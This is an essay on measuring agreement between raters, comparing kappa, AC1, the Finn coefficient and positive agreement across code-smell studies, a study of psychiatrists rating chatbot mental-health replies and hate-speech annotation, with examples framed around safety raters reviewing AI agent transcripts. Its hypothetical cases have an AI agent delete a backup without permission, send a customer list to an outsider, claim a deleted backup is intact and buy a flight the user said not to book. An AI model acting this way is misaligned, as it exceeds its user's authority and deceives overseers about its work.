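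Gwet's explanation is that kappa and pi calculate chance agreement as if the raters might have guessed on every item. He assumes instead that a rater knows the right answer for some items and tosses a coin for the rest. Two raters can then agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guessed, and they do so half the time.

Nobody can observe which items those were, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two categories. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts in one category. In the example with rare unsafe cases, this is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19, and half of that, 0.095, is the expected term in AC1.

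This estimate is the weak point for safety work because it treats rare flags as a sign that the raters mostly knew the answer. A tired rater who clicks "safe" on everything would also make flags rare.

Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is a better choice than kappa for unordered categories. Researchers who ran four experiments on God Class detection rejected kappa for similar reasons but chose the Finn coefficient. They cited the study by Schumacher and colleagues, in which developers agreed about most classes and still had a low kappa. They noticed that many obviously clean classes would raise the Finn coefficient too, so they limited the classes they counted. They described the results with the Landis and Koch bands, which were meant for kappa.

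### The case for kappa

Artstein and Poesio accept that high agreement with a low kappa is surprising, but consider it justified. Reliability requires the ability to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, raters can agree often without that ability. Reliability then depends on whether they agree on the rare category. They add that most of the labels may be correct even when reliability is low. If 95% of the items belong to one category, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will both choose the common label for about 90% of the items, and they will usually be right.

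Gwet's example supports this defence once the categories refer to safety. Suppose the 125 items are transcripts. Rater A calls two of them unsafe, and Rater B calls five others unsafe. Kappa is just below zero, which fairly describes the raters' ability to agree on which transcripts are unsafe. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

Vach and Gerke (2023) make the most direct criticism of AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that its expected term for two categories, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate *disagree*. In the example with rare unsafe cases, kappa uses an expected agreement of 0.905, while AC1 uses 0.095, which is 1 − 0.905. As one verdict becomes rarer, expected disagreement shrinks and AC1 rises, although agreement has become easier to reach. Vach and Gerke find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement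 with expected disagreement.

Vach and Gerke also show that AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as the raters' rates of positive verdicts allow. If two raters each give a positive verdict on 90% of items, they can disagree on at most 20%. At that level of disagreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76, which would be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Vach and Gerke therefore object to using those bands for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against it.

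Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa is not conclusive either. Vach and Gerke point out that he measures bias as distance from a "true" reliability defined within his own model of guessing, so AC1 naturally comes closer to it. They especially criticize people who press researchers to switch to AC1 and then apply the old bands, calling this "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use with its own scale.

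### Replacing one rater with a careless one

A simple test is to keep Rater A's five flags and change Rater B:

| Rater B's behaviour | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Finn | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags five, one of them in common with A | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Flags five at random (average result) | 0.905 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Flags five, none in common with A | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
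| Passes everything | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The rater who passes everything, like Observer C in the York example, gets the highest raw agreement, AC1 and Finn coefficient. A team that selected or paid its raters by any of these measures would reward them for never flagging anything. Even the rater who flags at random would count as "almost perfect" if the team applied the Landis and Koch bands to AC1 or Finn.

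AC1 and the Finn coefficient are therefore poor evidence that raters can find rare unsafe transcripts. They could still be informative if the two verdicts mattered equally and the team already had good reason to think its raters were paying attention.

Kappa passes this test, but its defenders can also claim too much for it. Gwet's 2002 paper calculates what happens when two raters each classify 90% of positive items and 90% of negative items correctly, and make their mistakes independently. The table applies this to transcripts and adds positive agreement, which follows from the same assumptions:

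| Transcripts that are truly unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The raters are equally accurate in every row, yet kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07. Gwet is right that kappa depends on more than the raters' skill, so a team can't conclude from a lower kappa that its new raters are worse than its old ones.

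The fall in kappa reflects a real problem. When 1% of transcripts are unsafe, only one in twelve of a single rater's flags is correct, because the rater wrongly flags a tenth of the safe transcripts, which far outnumber the unsafe ones. AC1 rises as the share of correct flags falls.

The kappa of 0.07 is low mainly because of the raters' false alarms, not because they miss unsafe transcripts. Each rater catches 90% of the unsafe transcripts, and both catch 81%. Catching every one would only raise kappa to 0.08, whereas reducing false alarms from 10% of safe transcripts to 1% would raise it to 0.42. This fits a warning from Erdmann and colleagues that, with very uneven categories, kappa mainly reflects how consistently raters handle the common category, or simply how common it is. Positive agreement has the same limitation. Both measures can show that raters flag different transcripts, but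 not whether the cause is missed cases or false alarms.

### Positive and negative agreement

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, argue that much of the dispute comes from using one number for two questions. One is how close two measurements are to each other. The other is how well the measurements distinguish the items in a particular group. A weighing scale with an error of half a kilogram is good enough to tell most adults apart but not newborn babies, although the error is the same. Kappa answers the second kind of question, so it depends on how varied the group is. A doctor with one patient usually wants to know whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis.

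They illustrate this with two rheumatologists who look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. The counts are invented to resemble the results of a real study. The doctors disagree on eight pairs whether they see the images in chronological or random order, so raw agreement is 0.83 each time:

| Order of the images | Kappa | Agreement on "progression" | Agreement on "no progression" |
|---|---|---|---|
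| Chronological | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Kappa is higher for random order, but a doctor needs the other two columns to know which verdicts to trust. With images in chronological order, a colleague would probably confirm a finding of progression but might well dispute a finding of no progression. Wrongly finding progression and wrongly ruling it out have different consequences for the patient, so de Vet and colleagues want both figures reported.

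The same applies to safety transcripts. A false "unsafe" may lead to extra review or delay a release, while a false "safe" may leave a dangerous behaviour in a deployed system. In the example with rare unsafe cases, the positive agreement of 0.20 shows that the team should not rely on one rater's flags. The negative agreement of 0.96 is barely above the 0.95 that raters would reach by flagging 5% of transcripts at random. A team that published only the average of the two, 0.58, would hide the problem with the flags.

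Positive agreement is not corrected for chance. Raters who flag at random reach about 0.05 if they each flag 5% of transcripts and 0.90 if they each flag 90%, so readers also need the flagging rates or kappa to interpret the score. Positive agreement is also an average over the two raters. In the earlier example, A flagged 70 transcripts and B flagged 30 of those 70. Positive agreement is 0.60, but A flagged all of the transcripts B flagged, while B flagged only 43% of those A flagged.

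Readers can calculate every measure in this dispute from the four counts in the table. The counts also show how little evidence is behind the positive agreement of 0.20. The raters flagged nine transcripts between them, and only one of these was flagged by both. Nine transcripts are too few to tell whether these raters would usually agree on one flag in ten or one in two.

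## How do the choice of items and the definition of a match change the result?

Before counting agreements, researchers have to decide which items to include and what counts as the same verdict. These decisions can matter more than the choice of statistic. For example, two papers about the same set of labels report almost opposite results.

Infrastructure as code is the practice of setting up servers with scripts instead of by hand. A security smell in such a script is a pattern that may lead to a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the text. In *GLITCH*, Saavedra and Ferreira (2022) presented a tool that looks for nine of these smells in scripts for three popular systems, Ansible, Chef and Puppet. To create reference labels for testing the tool, three raters each searched all 241 scripts separately and noted the line and type of every smell they found.

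At least two raters agreed on 99.1% of the flagged lines for Ansible, 93.9% for Chef and 95.1% for Puppet. But Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same labels in *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?* and found at least one dissenting vote on 175 of the 378 accepted issues (46.3%).

### How both results can be true

The 2022 percentages were almost bound to be high, because they required only two of the three raters to agree. Saavedra and Ferreira counted every line that anyone had flagged and recorded "none" for each rater who had not flagged it. If one rater flagged a line and the other two did not, those two agreed on "none". A line lacked a majority only if the raters gave three different answers, such as two different smells and a "none". All three raters agreed on just 12.7% of the flagged lines for Ansible, 20.3% for Chef and 16.5% for Puppet.

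Masoumzadeh and colleagues counted different items. They left out nearly all the flags that one rater raised and the other two overruled, and they seem to have included scripts with no smells. The original work's 214 accepted smells and 164 clean scripts add up to exactly 378, and the totals also match for each of the three systems.

The Ansible labels show how much the choice of items and the definition of a match matter. The published percentages fit a total of about 110 flagged lines, of which 44 became accepted smells. On about 65 of the rest, only one of the three raters had flagged anything.

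| Items counted (Ansible) | Number | What counts as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that anyone flagged | About 110 | At least two raters gave the same answer | 99.1% |
| Lines that anyone flagged | About 110 | All three gave the same answer | 12.7% |
| Accepted smells and clean scripts | 113 | All three gave the same answer | 56.6% |
| Accepted smells only | 44 | All three gave the same answer | At most 36% |

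The last row is an upper limit because 28 of the 44 accepted smells had one dissenting vote. The raters therefore disagreed about the smells more often than the 46.3% suggests, since the clean scripts raised overall agreement.

### The 1.6% figure for Java

Masoumzadeh and colleagues also looked at MLCQ, the dataset of Java code in which 26 developers graded the severity of four smells. Of its 4,770 samples, 1,235 had at least two reviewers, and the reviewers assigned different smells to only 20 of these, or 1.6%. The researchers concluded that smells are much less ambiguous in ordinary code than in infrastructure scripts. This would be surprising, because developers agreed poorly in most other studies of Java code.

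The comparison fails because each review in MLCQ gives one severity for one smell, as Madeyski and Lewowski (2023) explain in *Detecting code smells using industry-relevant data*. A developer who checks a class for Blob and finds nothing wrong enters "Blob" with a severity of "none", so the name shows only which smell the developer checked for. If one developer calls a class a critical Blob and another says it isn't a Blob, both reviews still have the name "Blob", and a comparison of names finds no conflict.

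This also explains why the 20 conflicts involved only two pairs of smells. MLCQ covers two smells for classes, Blob and Data Class (a class that holds data but does little with it), and two for methods, Feature Envy and Long Method, so no other pairs were possible. Each pair accounted for ten conflicts. Masoumzadeh and colleagues suggest instead that developers find the smells in each pair hard to tell apart.

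The developers disagreed about severity, probably often. If the first reviewer graded a sample above "none", a second developer checked it, and if their grades differed, a third reviewed it. Soomlek, van Rijn and Bonsangue (2021), in *Automatic Human-Like Detection of Code Smells*, counted the reviews for each sample. For Blob, 794 classes had at least two reviews, and 647 of these had three or more, which suggests that the first two reviewers usually disagreed about something. The disagreement may not always have been about Blob. Blob and Data Class have almost the same number of reviews (4,019 and 4,021), so developers probably graded both smells together, and a disagreement about either one could have led to a third review.

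Soomlek and colleagues thought that agreement was worst for Long Method, but some of their figures for it cannot be right. They scored the grades from 0 to 3, so four reviews cannot have a standard deviation above 1.73, yet they report an average of 1.96 for methods with four reviews. Their other figures are possible. For samples with three reviews, the average standard deviations are similar for Blob (0.70), Data Class (0.69) and Feature Envy (0.73). If two reviewers had always given the same grade and the third had always been one grade away, the standard deviation would be 0.58.

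MLCQ can't show how often developers disagree about Java code in general. Lewowski and Madeyski report that the last 5,115 of its 14,739 reviews were cross-checks, all of samples that someone had already graded above "none". About two thirds of the classes had only one Blob review, with a grade of "none", so nobody knows how many of them a second developer would have called smelly.

### Leaving out the clean items

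The raters for *GLITCH* searched about 13,000 lines, most of which contained nothing to report. Leaving out the clean lines was reasonable, because including them all would have brought raw agreement close to 100%. But the result can depend largely on how many clean items researchers keep.

In four experiments on God Class detection, researchers tried a compromise. They treated a class as a candidate if at least one participant had flagged it, and calculated agreement as if the program had twice as many classes as there were candidates. If the program had fewer classes than that, they used the actual number.

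The table applies different rules to the two raters from the previous section, who each flagged five of 100 transcripts and had one flag in common. The candidates are the nine transcripts that at least one rater flagged. The last row adds thousands of transcripts that neither rater flagged.

| Items counted | Number | Raw agreement | Finn | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that someone flagged | 9 | 0.11 | −0.78 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
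| Twice the number of candidates | 18 | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| All the transcripts | 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The same flags in a much larger set | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The raters' flags are the same in every row. Kappa is strongly negative when only flagged items count, because this excludes every item that both raters considered safe. As clean items are added, kappa rises towards the value of positive agreement, which stays at 0.20 because its formula does not use clean items.

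With two raters, the doubling rule makes the Finn coefficient equal to the share of candidates that both raters flagged. Suppose there are c candidates and both raters flagged b of them. They agree on those b items and on the c clean ones that the rule adds, so raw agreement is (b + c)/(2c). The Finn coefficient is twice this minus one, or b/c. Here it is 1/9, or 0.11, a sensible measure of how much their flags overlap.

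The rule works much less well with many raters, and the God Class experiments had groups of up to 13. Suppose each candidate in a program was flagged by only one of 13 participants. Of the 78 pairs of participants, 66 would agree on each candidate, and all 78 would agree on each clean class. The Finn coefficient would be 0.85, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale the researchers used, even though no two participants flagged the same class.

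### Do search tasks need a chance correction?

Saavedra and Ferreira did not use kappa or Krippendorff's alpha because, they argued, chance agreement is much less likely when raters have to find the smells themselves.

This is reasonable for flags. The Ansible scripts have 4,185 lines. If two raters each flagged 60 of them at random, they would have fewer than one line in common on average, and a match also requires them to name the same smell. All three raters are therefore unlikely to flag the same line for the same reason by chance.

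But the argument doesn't apply to the 94% to 99%, because those percentages also count agreement on "none". If three raters flagged lines at random, almost every flagged line would be flagged by only one of them. The other two would agree on "none", so the share of lines on which at least two raters agree would be close to 100%. Random raters would score higher than the real ones, who sometimes flagged the same line but gave it different labels.

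Real raters don't pick lines at random either. Anyone looking for exposed passwords will stop at a line that contains the word "password". Two careless raters could both search for that word and flag every result. They would often agree without judging whether any of the lines was dangerous. Safety raters who look for words such as "delete" or "bypass" could do the same. Positive agreement avoids the problem of the clean lines, but it cannot show whether raters agreed because they used the same shortcut.

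### One verdict per transcript or one per step

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent takes 40 steps. At step 12 it deletes an old backup without asking, and at step 31 it emails the customer list to an outside contractor. Two raters both mark the transcript unsafe, but for different reasons. Rater A objects to the deletion but thinks the email was part of the job. Rater B objects to the email but thinks the agent was free to delete old backups.

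| What the team compares | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on the whole transcript | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The verdict on each step | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| The steps that either rater flagged | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Kappa for the 40 steps is −0.03. The raters agree on the verdict but disagree about both events behind it. If the company then explains that the contractor was entitled to the list, Rater B has no reason left to call the transcript unsafe, and the raters no longer agree on the verdict.

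A high kappa for whole transcripts doesn't rule this out. Suppose half of a set of transcripts have no questionable steps and the other half have 20 each. Two raters independently flag each questionable step with a probability of one in ten, and each rater calls a transcript unsafe if they have flagged anything in it. Each will mark about 88% of the questionable transcripts unsafe and none of the others. They will agree on 89% of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.78, even though they choose among the questionable steps at random. The kappa reflects real agreement about which transcripts contain something questionable, but the raters would be little help to a developer who wanted to know what to fix.

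In these examples, one flag anywhere makes the whole transcript count as unsafe, which can hide disagreements. The joint test by the Singapore and Korea institutes instead required every criterion to match, which lowered agreement.

*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) measures agreement on one annotation task by character and by whole report. Two annotators marked passages in bug reports and labelled the kind of information each passage gave. They agreed on 78.6% of the characters, including those that neither had marked. For whole reports, the researchers checked only whether each annotator had used a given label anywhere, and the median kappa across labels was 0.57. The two figures are not interchangeable, because long passages count for more than short ones in the character comparison, and the report comparison counts a match even when the annotators put the same label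 on different sentences.

Steps can be hard to compare because one event may cover several of them. One rater may flag step 11, where the agent writes that it will delete the backup, and another may flag step 12, where it does so. Both have noticed the same event, but a strict comparison counts two disagreements. *GLITCH* defined a match just as strictly, requiring raters to name the same smell on the same line.

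### Different names for the same problem

Raters can also notice the same event and label it differently. In the infrastructure scripts, a line that sets the username to "root" gives the user full control of the system (the smell "admin by default") and also writes a login detail into the text ("hard-coded secret"), so both labels are correct. Masoumzadeh and colleagues found eight cases in which a rater chose "hard-coded secret" for a line like this, or for one with an empty password, but the accepted label was the other smell. In four of these cases, the rater had also recorded the accepted label.

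Strict matching on type also made the tool look worse. Of its 153 false alarms, 71 were on lines where at least one rater had flagged something. Masoumzadeh and colleagues calculate that if the tool stopped reporting a hard-coded secret wherever one of the overlapping smells was present, its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) would rise from 0.42 to 0.57 for Ansible, from 0.14 to 0.20 for Puppet and from 0.20 to 0.29 for Chef, though it would find no additional smells.

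Categories in a safety rubric, such as "deception" and "unauthorised action", can overlap in the same way. If an agent deletes a backup and then tells the user that the backup is intact, one rater may choose the first category and another the second. They disagree if the team compares categories, but agree if it compares only whether each rater judged the transcript unsafe.

### Merging grades of severity

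Turning grades into a yes-or-no verdict requires a cut-off, and moving it changes which raters match. Madeyski and Lewowski made two versions of the MLCQ labels. The first counted minor, major and critical grades as smelly, and the second counted only major and critical ones. Two developers who choose "none" and "minor" disagree in the first version but match in the second, while two who choose "minor" and "major" match in the first but disagree in the second.

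The cut-off also affects kappa by changing how common the smell is. About 24% of the Blob reviews had a grade above "none", but only 11% had "major" or "critical". For Feature Envy, the higher cut-off left 2,394 clean samples and only 20 smelly ones, too few to train a useful detector.

The method of combining grades matters too. Suppose three people grade a sample "none", "none" and "critical". Madeyski and Lewowski took the median, which is "none", so the sample would be labelled clean at either cut-off. Soomlek and colleagues took the average, which is 1, and in their first test of a detection tool they counted anything above 0.75 as smelly, so the same sample would be labelled smelly. In a safety evaluation, the person who chose "critical" may be the only one who noticed the dangerous step, and the median would discard that grade.

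Raters who choose the same grade may also mean different things by it. *ImprovMLCQ*, by Carneiro, Ribas and colleagues, defines a critical smell as one that needs immediate review and a minor one as having a slight effect on the system. But the developers who graded MLCQ had no specific guidelines for severity and relied on their own experience, so two who chose "major" could have disagreed about how urgent the problem was.

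### Samples that a monitor has chosen

To save time, safety teams may give raters only the transcripts that an automatic monitor has flagged. Saavedra and Ferreira chose the Chef and Puppet scripts in a similar way, by running detection tools and keeping scripts in which a tool had reported a smell they still needed. They hid these reports from the raters. In 95 of the 160 scripts, no two raters agreed on a smell.

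Agreement on such a sample depends partly on what the monitor flags, because equally skilled raters will agree more on blatant violations than on borderline cases. Some researchers want borderline items. *DACOS* (2023), another hand-labelled set of code smells, criticises MLCQ for ignoring how subjective each snippet is, and argues that most of its snippets may therefore add nothing new to a detector's training. That is a good reason to choose difficult examples for training, but agreement on them would be a poor guide to agreement on ordinary code.

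If a team sends a transcript to a second rater only when the first has flagged it, as MLCQ largely did with code, the team can measure how often the second rater confirms a flag, but not how often that rater would flag a transcript the first had passed. Kappa depends on both, so the team cannot calculate it from these transcripts alone.

Knowing how items were selected can also influence raters' verdicts. MLCQ's second reviewers could not see the earlier grade, but they knew they were cross-checking. Anyone who also knew how the project chose those samples could work out that a colleague had already found a problem. Raters who know that a monitor picked their transcripts have a similar clue.

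## Why do raters disagree, and does training help?

A user asks an AI agent to look for cheap flights to Lisbon. The agent finds one for €60 and buys it with the user's saved card. One rater marks the transcript unsafe and another marks it safe.

The second rater may have missed a line near the start in which the user wrote "don't book anything yet". Or the rubric may forbid "unauthorised purchases" but leave unclear whether a saved card counts as permission. The rater may see the purchase as a fault, but not one serious enough to call unsafe. Or the rater may believe that a useful assistant should act on what its user probably wants rather than stop to ask about every small payment.

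The possible causes are therefore overlooked evidence, a vague rubric, different thresholds and different values. A kappa of 0.3 could come from any of them, but each tends to produce its own pattern:

| Cause | Likely pattern in the data | What would bring the verdicts together |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked evidence | Disagreements occur on many unrelated items, and raters sometimes contradict themselves on a second reading | Pointing to the line |
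| Vague rubric | Disagreements cluster on particular criteria, and raters explain the same word differently | Rewriting the criterion |
| Different thresholds | One rater flags nearly everything the other flags and more, but both rank the items similarly | Agreeing on a cut-off |
| Different values | Each rater is consistent, and they still disagree after seeing the same evidence and discussing the rubric | One rater giving way, or following a rule they reject |

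The causes of disagreement can overlap. A rater who thinks a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm will flag more transcripts, so a difference in values can look like a difference in thresholds. Researchers can seldom tell the two apart from counts of verdicts alone, and usually have to ask raters for their reasons as well.

### Disputes about code

In *Revealing Developers' Arguments on Validating the Incidence of Code Smells*, Junionello, de Mello and colleagues had nine developers debate five pieces of code that developers in an earlier study had disagreed about. Four had to argue that each piece had a particular smell, and five had to argue that it did not.

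In the discussion of Long Parameter List, the group arguing against the smell claimed five parameters were acceptable. Someone in the other group pointed out that there were six. The first group kept arguing for some minutes and then conceded.

On Feature Envy, both groups kept their positions. One thought the method belonged in the parent class, partly because it called a method inherited from that class more than 20 times. The other thought this was acceptable and saw a standard design pattern in the code. The groups disagreed about what the count meant, so counting again would not have helped. But the researchers had assigned the sides, so the developers may have defended their positions longer than they would in a real review.

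Masoumzadeh and colleagues looked for the causes of dissent over the infrastructure scripts, where 46.3% of the accepted issues had at least one dissenting vote. They first checked whether one careless rater was responsible. Nuno Saavedra, the lead researcher on *GLITCH*, rated the scripts for all three systems, with a different pair of colleagues for each. He cast 59% of the dissenting votes for Chef but only 16% for Puppet. For Ansible, the three raters' shares ranged from about a quarter to two fifths.

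No single smell accounted for most of the disagreement either. Among the issues where one rater dissented, the most disputed smell made up 22% of the disputes in Ansible, 24% in Puppet and 40% in Chef.

Dissent clustered on certain combinations of rater and smell. Saavedra cast all 11 dissenting votes on unencrypted web connections in Chef and nine of the ten in Ansible. In Puppet, another rater cast all ten dissenting votes on missing default options. Such clusters could arise because a rater interprets a definition unusually or keeps overlooking the same thing. In one case the researchers could tell that Saavedra had overlooked something, namely a common Chef pattern in which database commands run as the "root" user, which has unrestricted access.

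Raters also missed some obvious cases. One Puppet script uses a web address starting with "http://", so the connection is not encrypted, but only one of the three raters flagged it. Masoumzadeh and colleagues found six accepted issues that only one rater had noticed, and thought more diligent raters would have caught them.

Other disputes arose because some categories overlap. The username "root", for example, fits two smells. The researchers recommend a rule for which label takes precedence. This would settle these disputes without raters having to read more carefully or change their views on security.

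### Four experiments on God Classes

The four God Class experiments were designed to find out what affects agreement. The participants were computer-science students at a Brazilian university, and most of the graduate students had worked as professional developers.

| Experiment | Participants | Programs | Preparation | Finn coefficient, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 undergraduates | Six small | A short talk | 0.64 to 0.72 |
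| 2 | 25 graduate students | Six small | Reading | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 25 graduate students | Four medium-sized | Reading | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| 4 | 17 graduate students | Four medium-sized | Reading, worked examples and group discussion | 0.52 to 0.84 |

Visual tools had no consistent effect on agreement, which rose for some programs and fell for others. In the first two experiments, each participant examined half of the programs with a tool that drew diagrams of the classes, showing their size and how they depended on one another. If people had disagreed because they couldn't see how a program fitted together, the diagrams should have helped.

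Experience had little effect on agreement. The average coefficient was 0.69 for the undergraduates and 0.72 for the graduate students who judged the same programs. The graduate students also matched the researchers' reference labels slightly more often.

The results for knowledge were mixed. Participants in the second and third experiments answered three questions about their reading. Those with better answers agreed less than the others in the second experiment (0.71 against 0.76 on average) but more in the third (0.56 against 0.50). The researchers compared Landis and Koch bands instead of the coefficients, so they counted a rise from 0.593 to 0.611 as an improvement but a rise from 0.501 to 0.574 as no change.

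Agreement was lower on the larger programs, where the average Finn coefficient was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the small ones. The researchers call this strong evidence that software size matters, but they also chose the classes differently. For the small programs, they usually counted some classes that nobody had flagged. For the larger ones, they asked only about the 12 longest classes in each program, most of which were good candidates for a God Class. Having fewer obviously clean classes would lower the coefficient even if size had no effect.

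The most useful comparison for training is between the third and fourth experiments. Participants in both read about God Classes beforehand. Those in the fourth also had a session of about two and a half hours with the researchers, who showed them examples and explained why each was or was not a candidate. The participants then judged other classes themselves, and everyone discussed the differences.

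| Program | Finn, reading alone | Finn, with examples and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| JMoney | 0.511 | 0.640 |
| jParse | 0.430 | 0.515 |
| Quilt | 0.608 | 0.841 |
| SQuirreL | 0.529 | 0.718 |

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.68. In raw terms, two participants disagreed on about 24% of the classes after reading alone and about 16% after the fuller training.

Training may not explain all of this. The two groups took the course in different semesters, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. The group that only read also used the visual tool for half of its programs, though the earlier experiments suggest this made little difference.

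A more serious problem is that the Finn coefficient rises when raters flag fewer classes. If raters flagged classes at random, reducing the rate from 30% to 10% would raise the coefficient from 0.16 to 0.64. The training may have made participants more reluctant to flag anything, without helping them choose the same classes.

Still, agreement rose on all four programs. The researchers had designed the discussion to bring people's thresholds together, and it probably did so to some extent. The trained group also matched the reference labels more often, but the researchers had based the training on the procedure they used to create those labels. Under that procedure, a class is a possible God Class if it has two methods that don't belong, and a definite one if it has more than two. The participants learned to judge as the researchers did, but this doesn't show that the researchers judged well.

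### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Agreement can remain low even after experts train together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages, which covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions, with three levels of severity and three levels of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 of the replies.

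The psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each score. Before they began, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored the replies separately, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average score from A | From B | From C |
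|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of possible harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
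| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

The reliability of a single psychiatrist's score, ICC(2,1), was below 0.30 on every factor, and Jafari and colleagues count anything under 0.40 as poor. The reliability of the three psychiatrists' average score ranged from 0.223 to 0.556.

Similarity among the replies may account for part of this. The average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, so the psychiatrists saw little harm in most replies, and the ICC tends to be low when items are similar. A psychiatrist's score was typically about half a point from the average of the three.

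Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be deadly. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The gap is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Replies about hallucinations divided the psychiatrists as much as those about suicide.

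Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but alpha can also be negative because raters keep to different parts of the scale. If rater A gives 100 replies a 4 and rater C gives them all a 2, their scores for the same reply always differ by two points. Two scores drawn at random from the pool differ by two points only about half the time, because both may come from the same rater. Observed disagreement is therefore about twice the expected disagreement, and alpha is close to −1, although neither rater has ranked any reply above another.

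The real scores were close to this example. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while A used 3, 4 and 5. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which also counts against the idea that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

### Were the psychiatrists careless or principled?

These differences mostly ran in one direction, whereas carelessness should produce differences in both. Across all the factors, A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%.

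General strictness doesn't explain the pattern either. C gave the lowest average scores for empathy and boundaries but the highest on both harm factors. Under Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a high score on those factors means little harm, so C saw the least danger. They misread these scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, and treat this as evidence of a consistent outlook.

Interviews held after the scoring give the best evidence that the raters applied different principles. A first asked of any reply, "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed replies that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so B could fail a safe reply for being cold. C emphasised users' cultures and circumstances. Because a chatbot cannot see these, C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.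 A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

These reasons fit the scores. C was surprised by how few replies contained the reminder, and a rater who requires it will give nearly all replies a low score.

But the rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. A reply gets a 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care where needed, and a 2 if it has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. No score fits a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. C could reasonably give such a reply a 2 because the disclaimer is missing, and A could give it a 4 because the advice is appropriate. A clearer rubric might have brought their scores together even if they still disagreed about whether chatbots need to give the reminder.

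The study also didn't check whether each psychiatrist was consistent, because each scored every reply only once. The interviews can't fully replace this check, since people may think of a principle afterwards to justify their scores. Jafari and colleagues have released the data, which would allow a partial test. C gave 28 replies a different score for boundaries, about 3.6 on average. If C was applying the stated rule, most of these replies should contain the reminder.

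Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped. They argue that long discussions may produce conformity, and that one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a defensible clinical principle. Their argument is plausible for boundaries, but they had no comparison group that received more training or no training. The study shows that agreement was low after 90 minutes of training, but it does not show that training has no effect.

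### Two aims of labelling

Whether the psychiatrists' disagreement is a defect depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In prescriptive labelling, all raters apply one policy, whatever they think of it. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views and the researchers record the range.

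To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but with different instructions:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
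| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the God Class experiments because the instructions were randomly assigned. Differences in prevalence don't explain the result either, because the agreement figures imply that the rarer label made up roughly a fifth of the verdicts in every group.

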